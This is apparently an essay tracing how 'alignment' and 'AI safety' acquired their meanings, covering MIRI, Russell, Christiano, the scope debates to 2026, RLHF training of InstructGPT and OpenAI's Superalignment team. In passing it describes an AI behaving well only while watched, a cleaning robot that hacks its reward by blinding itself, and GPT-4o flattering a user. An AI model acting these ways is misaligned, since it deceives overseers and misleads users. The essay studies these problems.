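| Goes to buy oranges and finds the shop shut | Yes | No |
| Buys oranges only because H is watching | No | Yes |
| Knows H wants oranges and buys apples to please the grocer | No | No |

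The third case matters most for safety. A looks perfect until H stops watching, so someone judging only by results so far would not notice anything wrong.

Christiano's definition is narrower than MIRI's or Russell's. It leaves out the problem of working out what is good or what people really value, which an aligned AI would try to solve but might not. It also leaves out boxing, because confining an AI with bad intentions doesn't change those intentions.

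| Problem | MIRI | Russell | Christiano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the AI to aim at the right thing | Included | Included | Included |
| Working out what people value | Included, as "value learning" | Included, by observing people | Left out, except that the AI should try to find out |
| Making the AI reason reliably | Included, and the largest part of the 2014 agenda | Not part of his 2014 statement | Left out |
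| Confining an AI that has bad goals | Bensinger's accounts differ | Left out, according to Bensinger | Left out |

Wei Dai, a frequent participant in these debates, thought the narrower definition made important problems look minor. An AI that sincerely wants to help might give people power faster than their moral judgement could adapt, or persuade them with moral arguments that are compelling but wrong. Under Christiano's definition, these are failures of competence rather than alignment. Christiano withdrew his earlier statement that the problems he left out seemed much less urgent, and agreed that nobody should use a definition to settle which research matters most. He still wanted a separate name for the narrower problem so that people could compare it with the others.

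Christiano in turn objected to the broad definition in the Arbital entry, where alignment is the study of how to develop advanced AI systems so that "running them produces good outcomes in the real world". Most AI researchers believe that their work helps to produce good outcomes, and on this definition even work that makes AI more capable would count as alignment research if it made good outcomes more likely. Bensinger defends the broad definition on the grounds that researchers who use a narrow one are tempted to ignore useful methods that don't fit it. That is a good reason to keep the broad goal in mind, but it doesn't answer Christiano's objection, because a field needs some way to say what lies outside it.

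Another participant in the debate pointed out that the narrow definition has its own problem. If a machine learns human preferences by inverse reinforcement learning, but starts from bad assumptions about how people behave and infers completely wrong preferences, it is hard to say whether it is trying to do what its user wants and failing, or pursuing something else. The apple buyer is an easy case because the mistake is small. Christiano had already conceded that the definition was "extremely imprecise". He warned against inferring a system's intentions from its training objective. He pointed out that evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, but humans aren't motivated to have as many descendants as possible.

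### How the word spread

Sometime between 2016 and 2018, Christiano renamed his blog "AI Alignment". In April 2018 the researcher Rohin Shah began the Alignment Newsletter, which summarised new research. He later argued for Christiano's approach because it separated an AI's motivation from its competence, and he thought poor motivation was the more urgent danger.

The word also became part of the name of the field's main discussion site, the Alignment Forum. The team behind LessWrong, an online forum where many of these debates took place, launched a test version on 10 July 2018 and the full site on 29 October, according to *AI Alignment Forum*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. The site replaced MIRI's Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum. "Agent foundations" was MIRI's name for its theoretical work on how an ideal agent should reason. *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*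 (2018) called agent foundations one paradigm among others and said that the team wanted a wider scope. MIRI helped build the new site, and the team imported all the old forum's content, according to MIRI's *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018). The site had between 50 and 100 members at first, and the team did not expect that number to grow quickly.

Wikipedia's editors changed "motivation control" to "alignment" in April 2020. That October, the writer Brian Christian published *The Alignment Problem*, which brought the term to general readers. Its subtitle, *Machine Learning and Human Values*, is closer to Russell's sense of the term than to Christiano's.

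### Shared work or only a shared name

The groups did share work, though the evidence is stronger for MIRI and Christiano than for MIRI and Russell.

Russell's group had the most precise version of the idea for use in its own research. In the group's cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a human and a robot play a game in which both try to maximise the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward. The robot has to learn it from the human's behaviour. Christiano's definition is less exact but still excludes a good deal. MIRI worked on exact technical problems under a heading that it deliberately left open. The Arbital entry describes "good" and "advanced agent" as placeholders for complicated ideas still under debate.

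Some research passed between the groups. In a MIRI agenda on machine learning, Taylor and colleagues (2016) asked how an AI could look for a cure for Parkinson's disease without, for example, filling the world with robotic laboratories that damage the biosphere. They began from the two obstacles Russell had named in 2014. Arbital lists cooperative inverse reinforcement learning among the field's current research areas. MIRI kept slides by Russell on its website, and in March 2015 the Future of Life Institute published a guest post, *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda*.

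The Alignment Forum most closely resembles the Berkeley museum's collection, since researchers with different aims could add to it and take from it what they needed. But these people already knew each other and read the same books, and Christiano received his grant when he still called his subject "control", so the word "alignment" may not have been what made the cooperation possible.

They also moved between the loose and precise senses. Christiano's *AI alignment topics*, an undated note to people seeking funding, defined alignment as building AI systems that "robustly advance human interests". This is close to MIRI's 2014 wording and much broader than his 2018 definition. The loose sense suited a call for proposals, and the strict one an argument about which problem to solve. According to Bensinger, nobody translated between Russell's and MIRI's uses of the term early enough.

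Up to 2018, hardly any decision required "alignment" to have a single meaning. Christiano said that essentially all of MIRI's work fitted his narrow definition, so the ambiguity caused few practical problems. In the discussion of his essay, he described a compromise under which alignment would also include coping with an AI that is trying to do the wrong thing. He eventually settled on "intent alignment" for his own problem, much as Brand and Jax had suggested separate names for the two kinds of resilience. "Alignment" by itself kept both the broad and the narrow sense, and researchers were still complaining about the ambiguity years later.

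## Which harms "AI safety" covers, 2015 to 2026

Many people who took up "alignment" also called their work "AI safety". "Safety" was the more familiar word because engineers already used it when discussing aircraft, bridges and medicines. People with no interest in superintelligence could use it too. Researchers, campaigners and politicians have since disagreed about whether AI safety covers every harm AI causes or mainly the danger that it could kill everyone.

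### How "AI safety" became respectable

David Krueger, an AI researcher who was a founding research director of the British government's AI safety institute, belongs to the community that worries about human extinction from AI. In an undated blog post, *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, he argues that people in the field adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 to make this worry look legitimate, by broadening the subject to include problems like self-driving car crashes.

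*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) is about accidents, in which a system does something harmful that its designer did not intend or expect. It describes five problems, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot as an example.

| Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess |
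| Scalable oversight | Throw away a stray phone as if it were a sweet wrapper, because it can't keep asking people what they have lost |
| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket while trying out ways to mop |
| Distributional shift | Use habits from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

Researchers could start experimenting on these problems immediately. For example, a designer might try to prevent side effects by penalising the robot for any difference between the room now and the room at the start. But the robot would then also resist changes that people make. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would look if the robot had stood still. This is better, but stopping suddenly can be harmful, for instance when the robot is carrying a heavy box. In Fujimura's terms, these were "doable" problems, like the ones that drew laboratories into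 cancer genetics.

Amodei and colleagues extended AI safety to everyday machine failures but not to discrimination. They thought talk of superintelligence often led to needless and imprecise speculation, though they expected their five problems to matter more as AI advanced. They wrote that they strongly supported work on privacy and fairness, but treated it as a separate class of problem.

This fits Krueger's account, since people worried about extinction and people building self-driving cars could both work on the list. It doesn't confirm the motive he describes, because Amodei and colleagues may simply have found the practical framing more productive, as they said. Some readers still connected the paper with the older worry. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, a 2021 guide, calls it the landmark paper of a field that "focuses on long-term risks" from artificial general intelligence.

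Other critics thought the idea of an accident was too narrow. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compared three of the five problems with real failures. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while the human operator was looking at a phone. Uber could check on its operators, but managers rarely did, and US accident investigators blamed an "inadequate safety culture". In a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the driver could have overridden the autopilot but had come to rely on it too much. Both cars had the safety mechanism a technical researcher would have asked for. Raji and Dobbe concluded that researchers also need to study the companies that deploy AI and the people who have no say in it.

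Meanwhile, some researchers wanted a narrower term. Krueger says that diluting "AI safety" had seemed useful at first, but a few years later people popularised "existential safety" to counter the dilution. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, examined 29 research directions for their potential to reduce the risk of extinction. They focused on extinction rather than catastrophe in general because extinction is fairly concrete and nearly everyone agrees that it matters.

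They saw existential safety as connected to present safety problems. In their view, the AI of 2020 was too limited to threaten humanity's existence, but a solution to a present safety problem might carry over to more powerful systems. Even unfairness, which they said people seldom count as a safety problem, could threaten humanity's survival if AI systems gained much more power. The new name let researchers say precisely which kind of safety concerned them. Krueger recalls that a fellow research director at the British institute called himself an AI safety researcher but not an existential safety researcher.

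### The dispute of 2023

On 1 November 2023, US Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech in London, the day before she joined the British government's AI Safety Summit. A White House official told reporters that one of the speech's three goals was "Defining AI Safety", according to the American Presidency Project's *VP Supplemental Pool visit to London #2* (2023).

In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons could endanger humanity's existence. She asked whether it isn't also "existential" for an old man to lose his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, or for a family when a young father is imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She said AI safety had to address "the full spectrum of AI risk".

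Harris widened "safety" to include present-day harms, and "existential" to cover the ruin of one person's life as well as the end of humanity. This made "existential" less useful to researchers such as Krueger, who were using the word to keep their problem distinct.

Other critics thought the attention to extinction distracted from people whom AI was already harming. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), written with Serena Oduro, makes this complaint and recalls how two prominent scientists had answered it in 2023. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, told an interviewer who asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance that the other issues cease to matter once everyone is extinct. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that digital intelligence replacing humans was a "more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination".

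These answers are about which danger is worse. The critics' complaint is also about whether attention to one reduces attention to the other, which a ranking can't settle.

Some critics distrusted the term "AI safety" however broadly people defined it. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) cites a 2023 essay by the linguist Emily Bender as an example of researchers questioning what the AI safety community contributes. Silva draws on a 2024 paper by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres that traces much of the community's thinking to eugenics. Someone who accepts that history would see little benefit in adding discrimination to the list of harms if the same people still set the priorities. The origins of an idea can't show whether a risk is real, but it is fair to ask who decides which harms count.

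### Whether "AI safety" is a boundary object

Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, argued that AI safety is a boundary object and compared two American documents that define safety differently. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights is about keeping risks, including discrimination, acceptably low in ordinary use. California's bill SB 1047 was mainly about models that could cause mass casualties or huge financial losses, so a model could meet either standard and fail the other.

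That is true, but the standards can still be compatible. A car has to pass both a brake test and an emissions test, which doesn't mean that inspectors disagree about what makes a car roadworthy. The two meanings of AI safety compete only for scarce resources, such as money, expert time or a legislature's attention.

As evidence of cooperation, Wang cited Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order covered civil rights, job disruption, biosecurity and the training of models by foreign actors. Wang also warned that the shared word can hide trade-offs. For example, the United States restricts exports of advanced chips mostly to compete with China, but people can present this as a safety measure. A more intense rivalry could make a catastrophe more likely.

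The four questions from the museum case give a mixed result:

1. **Do distinct groups use the term precisely in their own work?** They do. Amodei and colleagues mean accidents, which leaves out deliberate misuse, and Critch and Krueger mean extinction. But the most precise users often add a word, as in "existential safety".
2. **Does some joint work pass through it?** The executive order is weak evidence. It resembles the shared outline of California, but civil rights lawyers and biosecurity specialists could each obtain their own clauses without exchanging anything. The safety test results that developers had to give the government are a better candidate, because several groups could use the same report. Wang gives no example of their doing so.
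3. **Do they move between the loose and the precise senses?** Critch and Krueger proposed this when they asked which present-day techniques would still work on more powerful AI. The research literature shows little traffic, however. Silva identified 2,182 safety papers at ten leading conferences, and only 63 of them appeared at the three that specialise in ethics.
4. **What happens when a decision requires one meaning?** The disagreement comes out, as it did in California.

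SB 1047 prioritised catastrophic harms. One critic told KQED, a Californian broadcaster, that lawmakers had paid too much attention to existential risk and that she would rather they considered banning facial recognition in criminal investigations. In the same year, lawmakers heavily cut and then shelved a separate bill on discrimination by AI. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, observed that SB 1047 had exposed divisions within the AI community. The governor eventually vetoed SB 1047, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

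The executive order could list everybody's concerns, but the California bill had to name particular harms. The debate over the bill is still imperfect evidence of what people meant by "safety", because some opponents may have cared more about the burden on companies than about the word's meaning.

### The argument for counting every harm

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) ask which meaning of the term would be best. They defend what they call the Safety Conception, which counts a project as AI safety if and only if it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms" from the development and deployment of AI.

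They expect many safety researchers would agree with this if asked. It is close to the field's manifest concept, the one people think they are using. The operative concept, which determines how they sort cases, can be different. For example, a researcher might define AI safety as reducing harm but reject a paper on biased hiring software from a safety workshop as off topic.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini blame two trends for the gap. Under the Catastrophic Conception, the field is only or mainly about catastrophes from future systems. They point out that Wikipedia's article on AI safety begins with accidents, misuse and other harms, then adds that the field is particularly concerned with existential risk. Under the Engineering Conception, AI safety is work that uses safety engineering methods, such as identifying hazards and estimating their likelihood.

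They judge each conception by whether it explains why typical safety projects belong together, and by whether it helps to reduce harm.

On the first standard, they argue that the Catastrophic Conception leaves out too much. Research on interpreting models or making them resistant to attack applies as much to present systems as to future ones. The two kinds of harm can also share a cause. For example, a language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in its training data. The Engineering Conception excludes a different part of the field, including philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would have reasons to seek power.

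On the second standard, they imagine three research communities. One chooses projects by how much harm they are likely to prevent, another considers only future catastrophes, and the third considers only projects that use engineering methods. They conclude that the first would prevent the most harm, because the others rule out some good projects in advance. They add that a narrow definition rewards people for how they frame their work. If two researchers run similar experiments on today's models, only the one who connects the results to future catastrophe counts as working on safety.

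Their broad definition still excludes research on whether anyone has the right to exercise power through AI, and research on justice for people AI has already harmed, unless the work also aims to prevent harm. This gives some support to those who distrusted even a widened "safety", since many of them saw power and justice as the main issue.

The argument about explanation is the stronger of the two. The argument about harm relies mostly on Harding and Kirk-Giannini's assumption that a community with a broad definition would choose its projects on merit. Real funders also favour what is familiar and easy to measure, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves say that technical work is much easier to do and to assess on systems that already exist. A broad field could therefore neglect future catastrophes without anyone deciding that they matter less.

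They propose that researchers on both kinds of harm should publish in the same places, that companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that safety funders should consider projects with no mention of catastrophe.

### What researchers publish as AI safety

Two reviews have tried to establish what AI safety research covers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research on 1 November 2023 for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers by following references from 11 influential works. They kept 383 of the 2,783 candidates and sorted them by the risk each addressed.

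The most common risk was noise and outliers, where a system fails because its data are messy or unusual. The least common of the eight categories was "undesirable behaviour", which includes papers on systems that resist correction and the few papers that directly discuss existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a continuation of ordinary technological safety. They say that equating it with existential risk could exclude researchers with other motives, mislead the public about the field and make people who doubt existential risk resist safety measures in general.

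Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's search helped produce this result. "Robust" is an everyday word in machine learning, and many people who use it would not say they work on AI safety. The search also left out online forums and most preprints, where much of the work on extinction appears, as they acknowledge. The breadth they found is mostly in kinds of technical failure, and none of their eight categories is discrimination, although their title refers to safety for everyone.

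Silva used the opposite definition, counting a paper as safety if it was about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems and putting general work on robustness in another category. She used language models to classify 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by their titles and abstracts.

| | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in 2020 | 34 | 318 |
| Papers in 2025 | 1,282 | 1,213 |
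| Share of all accepted papers in 2025 | 6.4% | 6.0% |
| Share mentioning harm to people or social groups, 2020 to 2025 | 11% | 78% |

None of the safety papers named Black or African-diaspora communities, and only eight mentioned race. This is partly because Silva classed most work on social bias as ethics. She also checked the wording of abstracts, whatever the paper's category, and found that of the 254 papers focused on race, only 3 described racial harm in safety terms. Some of the others found that safety measures, such as filters for toxic language, harm speakers of African American English, but described this as an ethics problem too.

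The two reviews disagree about the field largely because they define it differently. Silva says that the scope of safety is a matter of choice, so counting papers can't show which definition is right. But her figures do bear on the charge that safety distracts from ethics. Ethics kept a steady 5% to 7% of papers while safety grew, so safety research did not displace it at these conferences. Safety may still have drawn politicians' attention away from ethics.

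### The case for a narrow scope

Someone can want a narrow definition of "AI safety" without thinking discrimination is unimportant. Critch and Krueger said that leaving other social problems out of their work was not a judgement of those problems' importance. They and others give several reasons for treating extinction separately.

The harms discussed as "AI safety" have different causes. When an algorithm denies someone healthcare, the fault may lie in its data, in the insurer that relies on it or in the lack of any way to appeal. Laws and audits can address all three. An AI system that humans could no longer control would be dangerous because of abilities that earlier systems lacked.

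Researchers also study these harms with different methods. They can document discrimination by auditing a system or interviewing people it has harmed. Human extinction has no past cases to study, so researchers rely on theory and on experiments with weaker systems. Critch and Krueger warned that a technique that works on today's AI but fails on more powerful AI would create a false sense of security. A field that judges its work by results on current products could miss that failure until it was too late to correct.

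Extinction is permanent, and it has no victims yet who can sue, vote or speak to a journalist. Critch and Krueger quote Jason Matheny's argument that extinction risk is a market failure, because an individual who pays to reduce it gets no noticeable benefit. If "AI safety" covers every harm from AI, extinction risk has to compete for money with problems that are easier to see and measure. Krueger thinks powerful AI may arrive within a few years, which would leave little time to fix a neglected field.

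Silva's data partly support this. Only 28 of the safety papers she counted, or 1.3%, were mainly about control, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. But this figure understates work on catastrophe, partly because each paper went into only one category. Research on interpreting models, the subject of 761 papers, could also help to detect a deceptive system. Companies and forums publish much of the other work on catastrophe.

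Krueger adds a political reason. He says the Trump administration and technology interests conflated AI safety with "wokeness" and used this to dismiss concerns about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. He thinks the early attention to racial and gender bias in language models made the attack easier. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh fear the reverse, that people who doubt AI will cause extinction will reject ordinary safety measures because they associate them with that claim.

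The best reply to the narrow case is that the two kinds of harm overlap in practice. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a 2026 paper on safety cases for advanced AI, notes that misalignment could cause harm well short of catastrophe. For instance, a model that flatters its users might amplify bias or do psychological damage. The Uber crash suggests that research on institutions also matters for catastrophes, because an AI company could build an excellent system for monitoring a dangerous model and still fail to look at what it reports.

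Silva objects more fundamentally that the line between catastrophe and bias depends on who is harmed, not how severely. She is right that harm spread across many people over generations can be catastrophic, and a definition that counts only sudden disasters would miss it. But extinction would still differ because nobody would be left to recover.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer the worry about neglect by saying that work on catastrophe would keep its priority in a broad field if that priority were deserved. They suspect it would not be, which is unlikely to reassure anyone who wants that work protected. A funder could protect it by setting aside money for "existential safety", while the rest of the field continued to call its own work "safety".

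### Still no agreed definition in 2026

Publications from 2026 still use "AI safety" in very different ways. In *Affective AI Safety*, Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) describe a field that has concentrated on harms such as misinformation, bias and unreliable systems, and they want to add emotional harms, including damage to people's relationships. *Astra* (2026), an Indian white paper, sorts AI safety risks in public digital services into 37 classes and excludes existential and catastrophic risks as speculative in India's current conditions. Silva (2026) describes a field that is organised around catastrophic risk and barely mentions people.

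*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) draws on safety engineering to criticise AI developers for treating a system as safe when it does what they intended. A system can meet its specification and still be dangerous, so safety engineers add separate safety requirements, for example to prevent collisions. By that standard, the accidents in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* are only part of AI safety, and alignment is not a kind of safety.

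The meaning of "AI safety" has not settled by Pinch and Bijker's measure. Writers still have to explain which harms they mean, and many put a different word before "safety", as in "existential safety", "affective safety" or "AGI safety". Krueger, who had wanted the narrower term, reports that people now use "AI safety" as shorthand for existential safety again, and also for a larger set of concerns.

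## Companies turn alignment into a training method, 2017 to 2024

In 2018 "alignment" was still mainly the name of a research problem. By early 2022 OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, was selling access to language models that it said it had aligned, with figures to support the claim. It trained them using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As other companies adopted RLHF, use of the word "alignment" spread too.

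### Learning a goal from comparisons

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to earn a high reward. A programmer normally has to define the reward, which is easy for a game with a score and very hard for a goal like "be helpful". In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had non-experts compare pairs of short clips of a system's behaviour, and the system learned its goal from their choices. This worked for Atari games and simulated robots. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach it a complex new behaviour.

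Paul Christiano began to use the term "AI alignment" that year, but the paper's abstract doesn't contain the word "alignment". It describes the aim as communicating complex goals to AI systems and reducing the effort that human oversight takes.

Language models gave the method a commercial use. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict the next word in internet text. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, David Krueger recalls that GPT-3 could translate "apple" into French if given a list of translated fruit names to continue, but did not follow plain instructions. He says many AI researchers had thought it silly to distinguish what an AI wants from what it can do, and GPT-3 changed their minds.

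### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned GPT-3 into a set of models called InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, whom they had tested for sensitivity to different groups' preferences and for skill at spotting harmful text. The prompts came from OpenAI's customers and from the contractors. The training had three steps:

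1. **Demonstrations.** Contractors wrote good responses, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. **A reward model.** For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. The researchers trained a second model to give each response a score that predicted these rankings.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model from step 1 answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and training adjusted the model to earn higher scores. Nobody rated these answers by hand.

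If the reward model scores one response *d* points higher than another, the predicted probability that a contractor prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the contractors' actual choices more probable.

In step 3, a model can learn to produce odd responses that the reward model wrongly scores highly. To limit this, the researchers subtracted a penalty of β × log(*p*/*q*) from each score, where *p* is the response's probability under the current model, *q* is its probability under the step 1 model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If a response has become ten times as probable, the penalty is about 2.3β.

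Ouyang and colleagues needed a definition of alignment before they could test how aligned their models were, and they called the existing definitions "vague and confusing". They aimed for models that act as users intend, and borrowed three criteria, "helpful, honest, and harmless", from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). That paper described its own account of alignment as "still vague". OpenAI made the criteria measurable by replacing each with something people or software could score.

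| Criterion | What it means | What OpenAI measured |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Helps users with their task | Which response contractors preferred |
| Honest | Does not make things up or mislead | Whether statements were true, since nobody could check what the model "believed" |
| Harmless | Does no physical, psychological or social harm | Whether text was, for example, violent, sexual, or unsuitable for a customer assistant |

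The researchers had first asked contractors whether a response was potentially harmful, but stopped because answering required too much guessing about how someone would use the text.

Contractors preferred responses from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's responses 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 was given a prompt designed to help it follow instructions. On tasks where the answer had to come from supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

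The results on harm were weaker. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic responses than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for a respectful response. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when users asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's responses were much more toxic than GPT-3's. The researchers found no significant improvement on bias. They had told contractors to put helpfulness first during training, though in the final tests contractors put truth and harmlessness first. OpenAI had defined alignment as following the user's intent, so a model that produced toxic text on request could be both aligned and harmful.

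### Whose preferences counted

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that few people had decided what counted as good behaviour. They wrote that they had aligned the model to the preferences of a specific group rather than to "human values" in any broader sense.

The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and two of them agreed on which response was better about 73% of the time. For most comparisons the researchers paid only one person to judge, so they often couldn't see disagreement. OpenAI's staff also shaped the result by writing the contractors' instructions and answering questions about difficult cases, and customers shaped it through their prompts. For most of the project, OpenAI picked its customers from a waiting list that had begun with its own employees. A customer's aims could also differ from those of the people using its product. For example,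 a company might want a model that keeps people on its platform as long as possible.

Ouyang and colleagues checked whether InstructGPT had merely learned the tastes of the people who trained it. A separate group of contractors, who had produced no training data, preferred it to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. But both groups came from the same hiring firms and were paid to follow OpenAI's instructions. The check also provides little evidence about the preferences of people who never use a model but are affected by its output. The researchers did not claim to have picked the right group, and thought that no system could match everybody's preferences.

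### The alignment tax

Training InstructGPT to give answers that contractors preferred lowered its scores below GPT-3's on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation. Researchers call such a loss an "alignment tax". *Code Red!* (2025), a paper on using language models for programming, describes two other kinds, the extra resources alignment takes and the delay before a company can release the model.

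Ouyang and colleagues reduced the performance loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original next-word training into step 3. The model then beat GPT-3 on one of the tests but still lagged on others. In *Our approach to alignment research*, OpenAI reported that some customers also found InstructGPT much less creative, a part of the tax it hadn't noticed from public tests.

The alignment tax matters because developers compete, and a company has a reason to skip alignment if it makes a model noticeably worse or slower to release. OpenAI's tax was low. The final training of the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computation that GPT-3 had needed, and customers on average preferred the result. OpenAI announced in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (January 2022) that InstructGPT models were now the default for its customers. This was the first time OpenAI had used its alignment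 research in a product.

### Why other researchers adopted it

RLHF resembles the standardised package that Fujimura found in cancer research. InstructGPT was trained in three steps, which anyone with a suitable model could repeat by hiring contractors and using a published learning algorithm. The results satisfied both customers and academic reviewers, and Ouyang and colleagues presented the work at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

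*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls RLHF the foundational alignment technique of the current era and reports that all the leading laboratories use it, citing statements from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A textbook, *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), teaches alignment as steps that follow a model's initial training on text. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) labels this stage of training the "Alignment Stage". By 2026 developers used "alignment" to mean both this stage and a property to assess before releasing a model.

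Research papers show the same pattern. Silva counted 398 safety papers on alignment training at ten conferences, and 37 on agent foundations and alignment theory, the kind of work MIRI had prioritized in 2014. Theorists often publish on forums, so the real gap is smaller. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) found that reinforcement learning papers at five conferences rose from about 138 in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025, and suggests that RLHF contributed to the faster growth at the end of that period. This increase is weaker evidence, because the number had risen every year anyway.

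It is less clear that the word "alignment" helped RLHF spread. Other researchers were already training language models to follow instructions, using collections of public language tasks, and described this as getting models to generalise to new tasks. OpenAI's contractors preferred InstructGPT to models trained on two such collections more than three-quarters of the time. A method that worked this well would probably have spread under any name. RLHF was a successful standardised package that seems to have brought the concept of alignment into mainstream machine learning, though the concept did little to spread the technique.

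*The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, an online essay by a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, supports this reading. He had tried to explain alignment in terms machine learning researchers would accept, and recalls the effort as laborious and mostly unrewarding. In his view, the alignment community's ideas gained acceptance because they described language models better. He now thinks the community should have paid less attention to mainstream terms, because adapting its ideas to them sometimes left it more confused.

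### What the new meaning left out

OpenAI's tests measured the preferences of a small group instead of the "beneficial goals" in MIRI's 2014 definition, and performance on a sample of prompts instead of reliability. They also measured only what the model wrote, so contractors would give the same rating to a model whose goal is to help and to one that behaves well only because it expects a rating.

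Krueger describes the change as a move from getting AI systems "to want to do what we want" to getting them to do what we want. The second goal is easier to test, and it again includes competence, which Christiano had deliberately left out. Krueger also warns that when a company calls a model aligned, it means only that the model seems aligned from the company's point of view. Telling whether a model is aligned is a separate problem, which he calls assurance and considers unsolved.

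Some readers stopped distinguishing the older alignment problem from the one RLHF addresses. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) described other criteria for alignment, including intent, as essentially similar to "helpful, honest, and harmless", or at least as needing similar techniques. But different problems can share a technique, and RLHF assumes that people can recognise a good response when they see one, which cannot be taken for granted in the older problem.

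Researchers also defined the method more precisely than its purpose. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) analysed 281 papers from 2022 to 2025 about making language models behave in socially desirable ways. The largest group, 75 papers, treated alignment as optimising for preferences. When the reviewers labelled what each paper was trying to align a model to, the most common label was "underspecified". Grinnell also left the purpose out of his instructions to collectors, although he knew what he wanted the specimens for.

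Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) go further in *Scopes of Alignment* and call alignment an "empty signifier". That description fits the term's use across the field, where they found people applying it to all sorts of goals, but it fits the companies less well. They themselves report that leading developers typically use the term to mean following instructions and being helpful, harmless and honest, which is a limited but definite meaning.

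Developers later used RLHF for purposes further from the original one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that much of the industry's effort goes into style and performance. It also gives an example of what can go wrong when a model learns to please. After an April 2025 update, OpenAI's GPT-4o replied approvingly to a user who said they felt like both a "god" and a "prophet".

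### Superalignment

At OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they were not directly addressing the older problem of aligning superhuman systems, though they hoped RLHF would be a building block for solving it. On 5 July 2023 OpenAI named that problem "superalignment" and announced a team to work on it. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company asked how people could ensure that AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent, and warned that such systems could lead to human extinction. It said RLHF would not be enough, because people can't reliably supervise systems much smarter than they are.

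Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. Most of the previous alignment team joined them, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). One member called it the "notkilleveryoneism" team, as Shapira reported in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*. Leike said in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) that he wanted to solve the problem by mid-2027.

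The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then run it on a vast scale. To check that researcher, the team would use AI to help people evaluate AI. It would also search for bad behaviour and for signs of it inside the model, and deliberately train misaligned models to see whether the team's tests caught them.

This recovered only part of the 2014 meaning. The team took on superintelligence again, but it asked how to make AI follow human intent and left open whose intent and whether that intent was good. OpenAI also called the problem "fundamentally a machine learning problem", whereas MIRI had wanted a new theory of how agents reason. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a superintelligence. A commenter on the essay about machine learning terms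 remembers this as an explicit attempt to frame alignment so that mainstream researchers could contribute, and thinks it did not succeed. The essay's author had considered the approach unpromising from the start.

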